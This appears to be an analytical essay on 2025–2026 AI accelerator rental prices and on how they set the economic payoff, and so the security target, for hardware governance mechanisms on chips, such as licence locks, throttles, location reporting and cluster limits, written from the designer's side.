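Indexes disagree enough about the B200's rental price to change an analyst's conclusions. Silicon Data reported a price of just under $5 an hour in January 2026, and Ornn reported $2.31 in early March. An analyst who compared the two figures would think that rents had halved during the worst shortage in two years.

Silicon Data's and Ornn's indexes were probably both about right and measuring different products. Throughout those months, Nebius charged $5.50 for a B200 on demand and $2.90 for one it could take back. Silicon Data tracks on-demand rates, and its figure is close to Nebius' on-demand price. Tunguz describes Ornn's figure as a spot price, and it is closer to the $2.90 rate.

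The direction of change is harder to reconcile. Ornn's spot prices for the H100 and B200 fell in the first quarter of 2026 to about 23% below their January level, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian report on the a16z data. One-year contract prices for the H100 rose steeply in the same weeks. In the spring, a16z's *Charts of the Week* also cited Silicon Data as showing that H100 rents had risen since the start of the year. Perhaps the spot market consisted of small leftover lots that were no use to customers who needed a linked cluster, so its prices could fall while contract customers competed for whole clusters. Or the spot index may have been based on few transactions.

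The Russian article, a second-hand report, has probably mixed up two comparisons. It reports that rents rose 54% for the year for the H100 and 143% for the H200. Its figures range from 9% to 143%, which is exactly the range Asianet Newsable gives for how far rents stood above what they would have been if chips lost value evenly over six years.

Even the B200 figures attributed to Ornn aren't quite consistent. If $2.31 was no more than 23% below the January price, the January price was at most $3.00, and a 120% rise would have brought it to at most $6.60 by October, but Tunguz gives $8.77. Different start dates or averaging might explain the gap, but an analyst who wants a number for a design standard should take it from the index itself.

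Measures of H100 rental prices also differ more than they appear to. In mid-October, an index of completed neocloud rentals was $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised on-demand rates was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Nebius had just changed its rate to $4.50. Around the start of December, S&P Global Energy introduced daily prices for four Nvidia chips, with separate figures for on-demand and interruptible service, which should at least prevent the confusion over B200 prices.

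### The price of a computation

An hour on a B200 provides far more computing than an hour on an H100, so the hourly rates alone don't show which is cheaper per operation. By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training, and a B200 about 2,250 trillion. Over an hour, that comes to at most about 3.56 × 10¹⁸ operations for the H100 and 8.10 × 10¹⁸ for the B200.

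In May 2026 Nebius charged $2.95 for the H100 and $5.50 for the B200. The price of 10¹⁸ operations was therefore

- $2.95 ÷ 3.56 = $0.83 on the H100
- $5.50 ÷ 8.10 = $0.68 on the B200

The B200 cost 86% more per hour than the H100 but 18% less per operation at peak speed. Real jobs run below peak speed, but the comparison holds if both chips reach about the same share of it. The B200 can also use a 4-bit format that the H100 lacks, which widens its advantage for running trained models.

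The same sum for other dates and for the H200, which has the H100's peak speed, gives these prices per 10¹⁸ operations:

| Chip | Nebius on-demand, May 2026 | Nebius on-demand, October 2026 | EconoTimes' implied price, 28 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $0.83 | $1.26 | $0.83 |
| H200 | $0.98 | $1.52 | $1.93 |
| B200 | $0.68 | $1.05 | $1.18 |

On Nebius' price list, the newest of the three chips cost the least per operation in both months. At the late November prices, the H100 cost the least per operation, and the B200 cost 42% more.

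The H200 does arithmetic no faster than the H100, yet in November it rented for more than twice as much. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, and faster access to it. A chip that answers questions with a large model spends much of its time fetching the model from memory, so for that work the extra memory can matter more than the faster arithmetic of a newer chip. Rental prices seem to reflect memory at least as much as computation. S&P accounts for this by also giving each benchmark price in dollars per million output tokens, the fragments of text that a language model produces.

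A usage meter that counts operations on governed chips would treat an H100 and an H200 the same, but at November's prices, an hour unlocked by tampering was worth $3.93 more on an H200 than on an H100.

### Why rents rose

SemiAnalysis blames three things for the shortage: demand for running models, known as inference; the cost of memory; and slow deliveries of Blackwell chips.

Revenue and usage figures both show the growth in demand. The annualised revenue of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $25 billion about a quarter later, according to SemiAnalysis. OpenRouter, a marketplace through which customers reach hundreds of models, handled half a trillion tokens a week in January 2025 and 164 trillion in late September 2026, according to its head of insights. Walker (2026) reports in *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* that the average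 price of a million tokens fell from $0.77 to $0.14 over that time. Customers' weekly spending therefore rose about sixtyfold, from roughly $385,000 to $23 million. OpenRouter may have won customers from elsewhere, so the market as a whole presumably grew less.

Software agents, which work through many steps on their own, have produced most of OpenRouter's tokens since February 2026. Older chips benefit partly because openly available models, which anyone can run on whatever hardware they have, account for about 60% of OpenRouter's tokens. Ornn Data's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026) argues that this demand extends the useful life of older Nvidia chips, and estimates that a fully used rented chip can produce a million tokens for $0.12 to $0.35.

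Rising memory prices pushed rental rates up by limiting the supply of new servers. In early 2026, the prices of two common types of server memory were heading for four and five times their levels a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost, which made new clusters less profitable, so some operators postponed or abandoned them. Digital Citizen lists packaging, networking, cooling and power as further limits on how fast complete systems can reach the market.

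By spring, customers ordering new Blackwell capacity had to wait until June or July, and buyers had already booked everything due to come online until August or September. AI companies that might have moved to new clusters instead renewed their H100 contracts, so those chips did not return to the market.

Demand for inference fits the evidence best of the three explanations. Contract rents had already started rising from their October low when memory prices rose sharply in January. If late deliveries had been the main problem, rents should have eased as the delayed clusters arrived in the summer, but the B200's rent rose from $4.95 in April to $8.77 in October. The split between H100 and H200 rents also suggests inference demand, since a general shortage of chips should have raised rents for two such similar products by similar amounts. The memory shortage may have raised rents further by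 limiting new supply, and nobody has separated its effect from that of demand.

Tunguz has a more specific theory, that jumps in the B200's rental price follow major model releases. He found that every such release since September 2025 came before or during a jump. But companies released major models so often that almost any jump would have fallen close to one.

SemiAnalysis also describes a feedback loop, largely unrelated to how much computing people need, in which fear of a shortage makes the shortage worse. Customers who had on-demand chips kept them for fear of not getting them back, and neoclouds rushed to buy hardware before prices rose. Some customers sublet parts of their clusters. Customers had hoarded chips in much the same way in 2023, and those chips made up most of the glut that Cheah described.

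### What the forecasters got wrong

When Nvidia was selling H100s to cloud companies in 2023, it projected in its marketing that they would rent for $4 an hour for four years. The projection held for less than eighteen months. Cheah then advised readers not to buy new H100s, when rents were falling by 40% a year or more. If rents had kept falling by 40% a year from $2.85 an hour in early 2024, an H100 would have rented for about $0.70 an hour in October 2026, roughly a quarter of the actual price in completed neocloud rentals.

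a16z's *Charts of the Week* recounts that late in 2025 the investor Michael Burry and others were still asking whether customers would keep paying for old chips once newer ones arrived. The one-year H100 rate had just reached its low. In spring 2026 SemiAnalysis predicted that rents were more likely to rise than fall, and rents for most chips did rise over the rest of the year.

Each new generation of chips does more computing per dollar, which is why people expected H100s to keep getting cheaper to rent. This limits the rent on older chips only if customers can get the new ones. When customers can't get Blackwell chips, the rent on an H100 depends on how badly they need computing.

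How long rents stay high depends on why they rose. If late deliveries were the cause, rents should drop when the delayed clusters arrive. A memory shortage could last until manufacturers add capacity, and meanwhile it raises the cost of every competing new server. Demand for inference could keep rents high for as long as customers earn more from the output than they pay for the chip. SemiAnalysis believes, based partly on its own staff's experience, that AI tools return five to ten times their cost. If so, rents could go much higher. Hoarding could instead lead to a later fall in rents. If customers who signed four-year contracts in 2026 find in 2028 that they don't need the chips, they will have the same reason to dump them as the start-ups had in 2024.

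The designer of a governed chip can't know which of these will dominate. Extending the latest trend would have predicted rents far too high in 2023 and far too low in 2025. Past swings are a better guide to how wrong an estimate could be. Ornn's B200 price rose 3.8-fold between early March and 20 October 2026, so a mechanism that was just expensive enough to defeat at the March price would have needed to be almost four times as expensive to defeat by October.

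The H100 is also a poor model for governed chips, which would be new when they entered service. In November 2026, the newest chips with a quoted rent cost three to four times as much per hour as an H100. A designer who uses the H100's rate of $2.95 an hour for a chip that rents for $10.85 would underestimate the first year's payoff from tampering even before forecasting how rates will change.

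## From an hourly rate to the value of a freed chip

An H100 that rents for $2.35 an hour earns its holder much less than that, because it stands idle for part of the year and costs money to house, power and repair even when nobody is using it. The original break-even cost, *r* × *h*, leaves out those expenses, so it overstates what an attacker gains from each chip.

The sum left after idle hours and expenses is the net rent. For one year it comes to

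*A* = 8,760 × (*r* × *u* − *m*),

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, *r* is the rental rate, *u* is the share of hours in which the chip does work worth paying for, and *m* is the running cost per hour. The running cost applies to every hour, used or not, because a data centre charges for the space and power it sets aside.

Suppose for now that a governed chip does nothing until someone frees it, so the whole net rent is a gain from tampering. Tampering would add less value if the chip could already do some work.

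### What it costs to run an H100

Data centres that house other companies' machines charge for each kilowatt of power reserved. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip. The table converts the average North American prices in the *North America Data Center Report* (2025), published by the large property firm JLL, into a cost per chip.

| Power reserved | H100s it can supply | Rent per kilowatt-month | Rent per H100-hour |
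|---|---|---|---|
| Under 250 kW | Up to about 200 | $327 (all in) | $0.57 |
| 250 kW to 1 MW | 200 to 800 | $194 | $0.34 |
| 1 to 5 MW | 800 to 3,900 | $157 | $0.27 |
| 5 to 20 MW | 3,900 to 15,700 | $144 | $0.25 |
| Over 20 MW | More than 15,700 | $129 | $0.23 |

The all-in rate presumably includes electricity, which larger tenants usually pay for separately, so part of the drop from $0.57 to $0.34 reflects that difference in billing. Rents have also risen since mid-2025. CBRE, another property firm, reports in *State of the Market* that asking rates for 500 kilowatts to 3 megawatts rose 7.9% in the first half of 2026. Its *Midyear Outlook* forecasts an average of more than $215 for 250 to 500 kilowatts.

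An attacker with about a thousand chips would be in the 1 to 5 megawatt band. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026), a study of how AI companies bill customers for hidden reasoning, assumes $150 per kilowatt-month and multiplies it by 1.1, which gives $0.29 per chip-hour. This is consistent with JLL's $0.27 plus a year of rising rents.

The same study prices electricity at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. If a chip's share of the server draws 80% of its maximum on average, the electricity costs about $0.15 an hour. Leaving the chip idle may not save much of this, because American data centres increasingly make tenants pay for 60% to 85% of their reserved power even if they use less, according to CBRE. Cooling and transmission losses could add a few cents. *GPU Cloud Economics Explained* (Patel and Nishball, 2023) puts those losses at about 25% in the newest centres that specialise in AI chips and 40% or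 more in most others.

*Who Pays for Thinking?* allows 3.5% of the capital cost a year for upkeep, or $0.17 per chip-hour. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), a study of inference costs by a Chinese healthcare software company, uses 3%, and CloudRift's *The True Cost of GPU Ownership*, a vendor's page, uses 4%. These percentages suit owners with a warranty. The maker is unlikely to honour a warranty on a tampered chip, so an attacker would probably need more spares. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), who ran 128 second-hand V100s (an Nvidia chip from 2018) for a year, kept 10% more chips than they needed.

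Hosting, electricity and upkeep add up to $0.61 an hour, or roughly $0.60. Patel and Nishball's figure for 2023 was $1,871 a month per server, or $0.32 per chip-hour, but that covered only hosting.

Nobody publishes what share of its hours a typical rented H100 spends on useful work. *Who Pays for Thinking?* takes 70% as its central case, with a range of 50% to 90%, and *Beyond Benchmarks* also gives 70% as an example of real use. In early 2026 customers were competing for every chip, so 80% seems a fair assumption for that market.

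### One year's net rent

The following illustrative example uses the one-year contract rates for October 2025 ($1.70) and March 2026 ($2.35), with 80% use and running costs of $0.60.

- At $2.35, *A* = 8,760 × (2.35 × 0.8 − 0.60) = $11,213.
- At $1.70, *A* = 8,760 × (1.70 × 0.8 − 0.60) = $6,658.

The rate rose by 38% between those months, but the net rent rose by 68%. Running costs stayed the same, so the chip's holder kept the whole increase. An analyst who scales the payoff from tampering in proportion to the rental index will therefore miss much of any rise or fall.

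The lower the share of hours used, the stronger this effect becomes.

| Share of hours used | Net rent at $1.70 | Net rent at $2.35 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2,190 | $5,037 | 130% |
| 70% | $5,168 | $9,154 | 77% |
| 80% | $6,658 | $11,213 | 68% |
| 90% | $8,147 | $13,271 | 63% |
| 100% | $9,636 | $15,330 | 59% |

The last row is more realistic than it looks, because a customer with a one-year contract pays for all 8,760 hours, including those in which the chip is idle. An attacker who would otherwise sign such a contract saves the full year's rent by freeing a chip, however little they use it. Idle time reduces the gain only for an attacker who sells the hours or who would otherwise rent by the hour.

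Lower running costs raise the net rent and make it vary less in percentage terms. At $0.40 an hour, which might suit a large site with cheap electricity, the chip would net $8,410 at the lower rental rate and $12,965 at the higher one, an increase of 54%.

The net rent reaches zero when *r* = *m*/*u*, which is $0.75 an hour in the main example. The decline that Cheah described in 2024 would have taken the H100's rental price below that by October 2026, so an analyst who trusted the trend would have concluded that a freed H100 would soon be worth nothing.

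### Three years at different prices

A chip runs for several years, and a dollar of rent in the third year is worth less than a dollar now, because the holder could have invested the money in the meantime. Discounting adjusts for this by dividing each year's net rent by the interest it could have earned. If *i* is the yearly interest rate and *W* is the worth of a freed chip to its holder, then over three years

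*W* = *A*₁/(1 + *i*) + *A*₂/(1 + *i*)² + *A*₃/(1 + *i*)³.

O'Gara and colleagues assume a chip stays worth running for roughly three years. Published interest rates vary with the borrower. CBRE reports that one developer sold bonds for an AI data centre at a yield of 6.25% in the spring of 2026, *Who Pays for Thinking?* uses 9.33%, and Patel and Nishball used 13% in 2023 for a poorly run new cloud company. The table uses 10%. All three price paths start at $2.35 an hour. The falling path cuts the rate by 40% each year, as in Cheah's account, and the rising path raises it by 20% each year, which is an invented figure.

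| Price path | Net rent, year 1 | Net rent, year 2 | Net rent, year 3 | Worth today (*W*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling 40% a year | $11,213 | $4,625 | $673 | $14,521 |
| Flat | $11,213 | $11,213 | $11,213 | $27,885 |
| Rising 20% a year | $11,213 | $14,507 | $18,459 | $36,051 |

The chip is worth two and a half times as much on the rising path as on the falling one, although nobody could tell the two paths apart in the first year. The interest rate matters much less. On the flat path, raising it from 6.25% to 13% lowers *W* from $29,834 to $26,475. Analysts can therefore improve the estimate more by working on the price forecast than by refining the interest rate.

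The estimated value of a freed chip also depends on the starting rate. If the rate stayed flat at October 2025's $1.70 an hour, the value would be $16,556. Five months later, a designer's target based on that rate would have been too low by more than $11,000 per chip.

Three years may also be too short, because high rents keep old chips in service. An owner keeps a chip running as long as the rent exceeds the running costs. On the falling path, the rent drops below those costs in the fourth year. On the flat path it stays above them, and five years of rent would be worth $42,505. In 2023 Patel and Nishball called an eight-year life for these chips "utter nonsense", but by 2026 their firm, SemiAnalysis, was arguing that higher rents had lengthened the useful life of existing chips.

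A chip that can still be sold after three years is worth more than the table shows. Each $1,000 of resale value adds $751 to what the chip is worth today. Second-hand prices are a poor guide to what a three-year-old chip would sell for. Cao and colleagues found that an A100 that cost $12,000 at its launch in 2020 sold for $1,900 in March 2026, and that a V100 fell from $10,000 to $60 in just under eight years. They fitted curves in which chips lose value faster as they age, but they had no prices for the first three years or so. Their curve for the A100 implies that it lost only about 8% of its value in that time, which is hard to believe of a computer chip.

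The risk of seizure, by contrast, lowers *W*. Suppose the authorities have a one-in-five chance each year of finding and removing the chip, and that the attacker then loses that whole year's rent and all later rent. On the flat path, *W* drops from $27,885 to $18,399. An attacker who expects inspectors therefore has less reason to pay for an expensive attack, even if rents stay high.

### Why it matters who already owns the chip

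The calculation so far leaves out the price of the chip. That is wrong for an attacker who still has to buy it, because in a competitive market the price of a machine already reflects the rent it can earn.

Economists call the yearly cost of holding a machine its user cost of capital. Dale Jorgenson developed the idea in 1963, and *The Hall-Jorgenson Model of Investment*, a set of teaching notes, derives the simplest version from an investor's choice. The investor can leave a sum *P* in the bank and earn interest of *i* × *P*. Or they can buy a machine for *P*, rent it out for a year and sell it. The machine earns a net rent of *A* but loses a share *d* of its value with age. If the price of new machines stays steady, the two choices are equally good when

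*A* = (*i* + *d*) × *P*.

If *A* were higher, investors would buy more machines and rent them out until competition brought the rent down, and if it were lower, nobody would buy any. So in the long run the rent covers interest and loss of value, plus the running costs that *A* leaves out. Hulten (1991), in *The Measurement of Capital*, states the same condition as an equality between the purchase price of a new machine and *W*, the present value of the rents that its owner expects from it.

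The condition seems to hold roughly for AI chips. *Who Pays for Thinking?* starts from a server that costs $285,000, adds 18% for networking and storage, and spreads the total over five years at 9.33% interest, which gives a capital cost of $1.24 per chip-hour. With hosting and upkeep included, and the chip in use 70% of the time, the owner needs about $2.40 per hour of use to cover costs other than electricity. The study presents its rates as scenarios, not as any owner's actual accounts, but $2.40 is close to the $2.74 per hour that customers were paying neoclouds for an H100 in the same month, October 2026.

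Over shorter periods, rent can differ from user cost. Hulten distinguishes the rent that investors expected when they bought a machine from the rent it actually earns. The number of machines is fixed over such periods, so when demand jumps, their owners collect whatever customers will pay. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, used a cost of $1.42 an hour for an H100 before any rental profit. The one-year contract rate exceeded that cost by $0.28 an hour in October 2025 and $0.93 in March 2026. Owners who had bought early gained from the shortage, while higher server prices offset some of that gain for later buyers.

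The gap looks much wider at list prices. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) reports that a year's rent on a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips, at on-demand prices, far exceeds the rack's capital cost plus a year's operating costs. Owners probably earn less than this because they rent out few of their hours at the list price, which is another reason to start from contract rates.

An attacker who pays full price has little to gain. According to Patel and Nishball, a server with eight H100s cost a hyperscaler about $190,000 in August 2025, or $250,000 with storage and networking. The higher figure works out to $31,250 per chip, and smaller buyers presumably paid more. The table compares that cost with the flat path's $27,885, assuming no resale value.

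| Attacker's position | What the chip costs the attacker | Gain before tampering costs |
|---|---|---|
| Buys at full price | $31,250 | −$3,365 |
| Buys the server at half price because the chips are governed | $19,375 | $8,510 |
| Owns the chip but could sell it locked for $18,500 | $18,500 (the forgone sale) | $9,385 |
| Owns the chip and can neither use nor sell it locked | $0 | $27,885 |

The buyer who pays full price would recover the loss by selling the equipment for about $4,500 after three years, or about $7,100 if tampering cost another $2,000. An honest buyer makes much the same investment without paying for the tampering. Someone who can rent or buy ungoverned chips legally has no financial reason to buy governed ones and free them.

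An owner who could sell a locked chip to someone willing to follow the rules gives up that sale by keeping it. Cao and colleagues give a price of $18,500 for a second-hand H100 in March 2026, which is the figure in the table. At that price, the owner gains only about a third of the $27,885 net rent by tampering. Owners gain the full amount if their chips are worthless to them unless they tamper, as with a company that has lost its licence and cannot export or resell its hardware.

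A large discount on governed chips may not last. If many people could free a governed chip for $2,000, they would bid up the price until the discount was about $2,000. A governed chip can stay much cheaper than an ordinary one only while tampering is expensive or rare. Only the few attackers who can tamper for less than everyone else would profit.

### The number of chips that makes an attack pay

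Over *n* chips, tampering costs *F*/*n* + *v* per chip, a share of the one-off cost plus the cost of treating that chip. The attack breaks even when this equals the gain per chip, *G*, so the break-even number is

*n* = *F*/(*G* − *v*).

Suppose that a method costs $10 million to develop and $2,000 to apply to each chip. Both figures are invented. For owners of otherwise useless chips who count only one year's net rent, the attack breaks even at

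- 10,000,000 ÷ (11,213 − 2,000), or 1,086 chips, at $2.35 an hour
- 10,000,000 ÷ (6,658 − 2,000), or 2,148 chips, at $1.70 an hour

The higher rental rate halves the number of chips needed, even though the mechanism and the attack are unchanged. A mechanism that was strong enough against an owner of 1,500 chips in October 2025 would have been too weak by March.

| Chips freed | Tampering cost per chip | Pays within a year at $1.70? | Pays within a year at $2.35? | Pays over three years at a flat $2.35? |
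|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $102,000 | No | No | No |
| 1,000 | $12,000 | No | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | $7,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | $3,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Over three years, the break-even number is 387 chips on the flat path, 799 on the falling path and 294 on the rising one. Fleets of these sizes are small for AI companies, though not for most criminals. A fully equipped fleet of 387 H100s would have cost about $12 million in 2025 and would need roughly half a megawatt of power.

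These numbers apply to an attacker whose locked chips are worthless. On the same flat path, an owner who could sell each chip for $18,500 would need 1,355 chips to break even, and a buyer who paid half price would need 1,537. A buyer who paid full price could not break even with any number of chips, because each extra chip adds to the loss.

So the value of a freed chip alone cannot settle the argument's fourth premise, that a mechanism is strong enough if defeating it costs more than the payoff. A freed H100 provides each of these attackers with the same $27,885 of computing, but the attack is ruinous for one, pays off at a few hundred chips for another, and pays off only at well over a thousand for the rest. A designer who knows only the value per chip cannot tell which attacker to plan for.

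Uncertainty about the attack raises the threshold, because the attacker has to spend the $10 million before knowing whether the method will work. With an even chance of failure, the break-even number for one year at $2.35 doubles to 2,171, since only successful attempts earn anything back. Sharing makes the threshold easier to reach, because someone who finds a working method can sell it to other owners. *n* is then the number of vulnerable chips that all of them hold, which may be far larger than any one fleet.

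O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping *n* small by varying chip designs, for instance by building key parts from reconfigurable circuits. A method that works on one design would then work on only a fraction of the chips. With four equally common designs, each needing its own $10 million method, an attacker with a mixed fleet would need 4,342 chips to break even on all four methods in a year, compared with 1,086 if every chip had the same design.

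Raising *v* is more effective against very large fleets. For a fleet of 100,000 chips, one year's net rent at $2.35 an hour, less $2,000 a chip, is $921 million. Developing the method would have to cost more than that to deter the owner, and it is hard to imagine a chip so difficult to study. But if applying the method to each chip costs more than the chip can earn, the attack loses money at any scale.

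*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes thousands of separate security blocks, which could raise *v* in this way. If an attacker had to disable 10,000 blocks one by one, a cost of $2.79 per block would use up the flat path's $27,885. This holds only if each block needs its own attack. A flaw common to all the blocks would turn most of that expense into a one-off cost, which the attacker could spread over the fleet.

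Raising *v* costs compliant owners money. Drawing on smartcards and payment terminals, Ansari points out that protecting a chip against attackers who measure its physical behaviour takes area, power and design effort that the current proposals don't account for. If the protection reduced each H100's output by 1%, a compliant owner would lose about $165 per chip a year at the March rate, or $16.5 million across a fleet of 100,000 chips.

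## How much of the value the tampering itself adds

The H100 in the last example earns a net rent of $11,213 a year once its restrictions are removed. The attacker gains that full amount only if the chip was useless before the tampering. Some licence designs would make it useless, but most other proposed mechanisms leave the chip partly usable, and the value of that existing use should be subtracted from the attacker's gain.

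What tampering adds is the unlocked value: the chip's value to its holder after tampering, minus its value to the same holder with the mechanism working. Suppose the mechanism leaves the chip a share *s* of its normal output. The locked chip then has a net rent of 8,760 × (*s* × *r* × *u* − *m*) a year. Subtracting this from the freed chip's net rent cancels the running costs *m*, because the holder pays them either way, and leaves

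*U* = 8,760 × (1 − *s*) × *r* × *u*.

The one exception to the formula is a locked chip that earns less than its running costs. Its holder will switch it off, so its locked value is zero and *U* is the whole net rent. At $2.35 an hour, with 80% use and running costs of $0.60, this happens when *s* is below about 32%.

The table applies this to four kinds of mechanism over one year.

| What the mechanism does | Net rent, locked | Net rent, freed | Unlocked value |
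|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the chip, or cuts it to 1% of its speed | $0 (switched off) | $11,213 | $11,213 |
| Holds the chip to half speed | $2,978 | $11,213 | $8,234 |
| Reports location or use | $11,213 | $11,213 | $0 |
| Keeps the chip out of large clusters | Set by the single-server rate | Set by the cluster rate | $701 for each $0.10 an hour between the two rates |

(The half-speed row is a dollar out because of rounding.)

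### Chips that stop without a licence

Under the RAND licensing scheme that Ansari describes, an unlicensed H100 running at 1% of its speed would bring in about $165 a year and cost $5,256 to run. A sensible holder would turn it off, so the remaining 1% has no economic value. The security module in CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) would go further and block a chip from operating at all unless it had valid software and, where the rules require one, a current licence.

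Such a licence might not require new chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes a minimal version delivered by firmware update, and estimates that existing chips with certain common security features could support it within a year. If so, the H100's rent would be the right price for some governed chips, not just a stand-in for a future model's.

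Tampering sometimes adds less than the full net rent. A smuggled chip with three months left on its licence will earn about $2,803 before it stops, even without tampering, which leaves $8,410 to gain in the first year. A lawful owner who expects the regulator to renew the licence gains no extra running time from tampering. But if that owner sees a one-in-ten chance of losing the licence for a year, tampering is worth about $1,121 a year as insurance.

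Hosting contracts, by contrast, increase the value that tampering adds, because switching a chip off saves little if the owner has already promised to pay for the space and power. In the extreme case, where the owner can avoid none of the $5,256, freeing the chip turns a yearly loss of $5,091 into a profit of $11,213. That is a gain of $16,304, well above the net rent.

### Chips that run slowly

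If a governed chip runs at half speed, tampering unlocks half of the gross rent, not half of the net rent. The slow chip takes up the same space and needs much the same upkeep, so tampering adds income without adding much cost. Halving the net rent would give $5,606 and set the security target about a third too low.

This assumes that customers would pay half price for a half-speed chip, but they might well pay less. A job that spreads its work evenly over many chips tends to run at the speed of the slowest one, so a customer with a cluster of normal H100s may not want a slow one at any price. The value unlocked by tampering would then be closer to what it is for a chip that doesn't run at all.

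"Half speed" is also hard to define, because a restriction can slow one phase of running a language model and hardly affect another. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated an Nvidia A100 and restricted parts of its memory system one at a time. They measured the effect on prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt at once, and on decode, in which it produces the answer one token at a time. Cutting the chip's main shared cache (a small, fast store close to the processor) to an eighth of its size reduced prefill performance by up to 80% and hardly affected decode. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly reduced decode performance by 80%, with almost no loss in prefill.

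Suppose a governed H100 behaved like the simulated chip with the small cache. If it did only prefill, it would run at a fifth of its normal speed, too slow to cover its costs, and tampering would unlock the full $11,213. If it did only decode, it would lose almost no speed, so tampering would unlock almost no value. A company with both governed and ungoverned chips could assign decode to the governed ones instead of tampering with them. The value that tampering unlocks therefore depends on the most valuable job the governed chip can still do. Averaging over all jobs would overstate both how restrictive the mechanism is and how much defeating it is worth.

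Ma and colleagues found that slowing the clocks affects both phases more broadly. They left this method out of their final designs because they wanted to slow particular AI workloads without disturbing everything else on the chip.

Their throttle is meant to act only when something triggers it, such as signs that an AI model is misbehaving. If it held a chip to half speed for 5% of the year, tampering would unlock only $412. They assume that an attacker can't alter the chip's hardware, so their results show how much a throttle would cost its owner but not how hard it would be to defeat.

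### Chips that only report

A mechanism that reports a chip's location or counts its operations doesn't reduce the hours the chip can be used, so defeating it adds no hours. Measured by rental price, the tampering is therefore worth nothing, and any protection would be strong enough.

Anyone holding smuggled chips would care a good deal about whether the chips report their true location. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites estimates that more than a million Nvidia chips, of models that the company had deliberately downgraded, have reached China through grey markets since October 2022.

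They stand to lose rent. The last section valued an H100 at $27,885 over three years at a flat rate, or $18,399 if the authorities had a one-in-five chance of seizing it each year. If the report is the only thing that creates that risk, suppressing it is worth the difference, $9,486 per chip. The attacker gains no hours compared with today but keeps hours that a seizure would have taken. They also risk fines, prison and the loss of a supplier, which an accelerator's rent can't measure.

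Reporting and disabling may not stay separate either. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that governments could use location reports to deactivate chips that turn up in export-controlled countries. Ansari describes a related proposal for "region locking", in which a chip stops working if nobody can verify where it is. Under that rule, blocking the report would disable the chip, so an attacker would also have to defeat the lock. Tampering would then unlock the same value as it does on a chip with an expired licence.

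Tampering can even reduce a chip's value to an honest owner. O'Gara and colleagues point out that location checks give owners a cheap way to prove that they still have their chips. If governments allow wider sales in return for such proof, tampering that disables the checks makes a chip less valuable.

### Chips kept out of large clusters

The gain from defeating a cluster limit is the rent on a chip in a large, fast network minus the rent on the same chip in a small group. At 80% use, each ten-cent difference in hourly rent comes to $701 per chip a year, before subtracting the cost of the extra network equipment.

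The pairs of prices that come closest to measuring this difference also reflect other differences. Cheah's figures from August 2024 are $1 to $2 an hour for small lots at auction and an expected $2.90 for large clusters. That gap of $0.90 to $1.90 would be worth $6,307 to $13,315 a year, but much of it must reflect the short terms on the small lots. In Amazon's spot prices from June 2026, the smaller server was the more expensive one, with a single-H100 server costing 39% more per chip than an eight-chip server. Those two prices come from the same seller on the same day and on the same terms, but they compare one chip with eight, while the question is how eight compare with several thousand.

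Ordinary cloud servers might supply a better pair of prices to compare. Ansari discusses a proposal to limit communication outside an approved group of chips to less than 1 gigabyte a second. The spot servers that Lai and colleagues used had an outside connection of 6.25 gigabytes a second for eight chips, or about 0.8 per chip. If the limit applied to each chip, those servers would already comply. Comparing their price with that of the same chips in a fast cluster, rented on the same terms, would come close to measuring the value lost to the limit.

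Even a good pair of quotes would describe only the average customer. A larger network adds nothing for someone who runs finished models that fit on one server. It is more useful for training models, though perhaps less so each year, since training methods that need little communication are improving. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and that one of these projects, INTELLECT-1, exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether these methods can keep up with the largest models.

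Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models actors who weigh the value of a capability against the cost of acquiring it. For an attacker who wants a frontier model and has no legal way to rent a cluster, that comparison is more relevant than an hourly rental price. Sytsma also expects the cost of reproducing a capability to fall as hardware and algorithms improve. A cluster limit that blocks a certain model today may therefore not block it in a few years, and defeating the limit would then add nothing for an attacker who wanted only that model.

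A value per chip is a little misleading here. The first chip an attacker frees from a cluster limit is worth no more than before, because it has no other freed chips to communicate with. The gain appears only when enough of the fleet can communicate, so it belongs to the cluster as a whole, and dividing it by the number of chips gives only an accounting average.

### When a failed attempt ruins the chip

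Some designs would punish failure. Ansari describes one in which the chip permanently disables itself by blowing microscopic fuses when it detects physical intrusion. An attacker then risks whatever the locked chip was worth. If *f* is the chance that an attempt destroys the chip, the expected gain is

(1 − *f*) × *A*(free) − *A*(locked).

With a one-in-five chance of destruction, one year's expected gain before tampering costs is

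- $8,970 for a chip that did nothing while locked
- $5,992 for a chip held to half speed
- −$2,243 for a chip that only reported, leaving aside the value of concealment.

The owner of a disabled chip loses no rent if tampering destroys it, so they should accept almost any odds if the attempt is cheap enough. The owner of a chip slowed to half speed still has rent to lose, and should not tamper if the chance of destroying the chip is above 73%. A mechanism therefore needs less physical protection against owners who only want the rent when it leaves them more of the chip's rental value. A designer who assumes that tampering gains the full net rent for every mechanism will overspend on protecting those that leave the chip partly usable.

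### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

A chip company has already tried something like the half-speed case with a product whose hourly income was public. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a call for research proposals, cites the product as an example of hardware that enforces rules about its own use.

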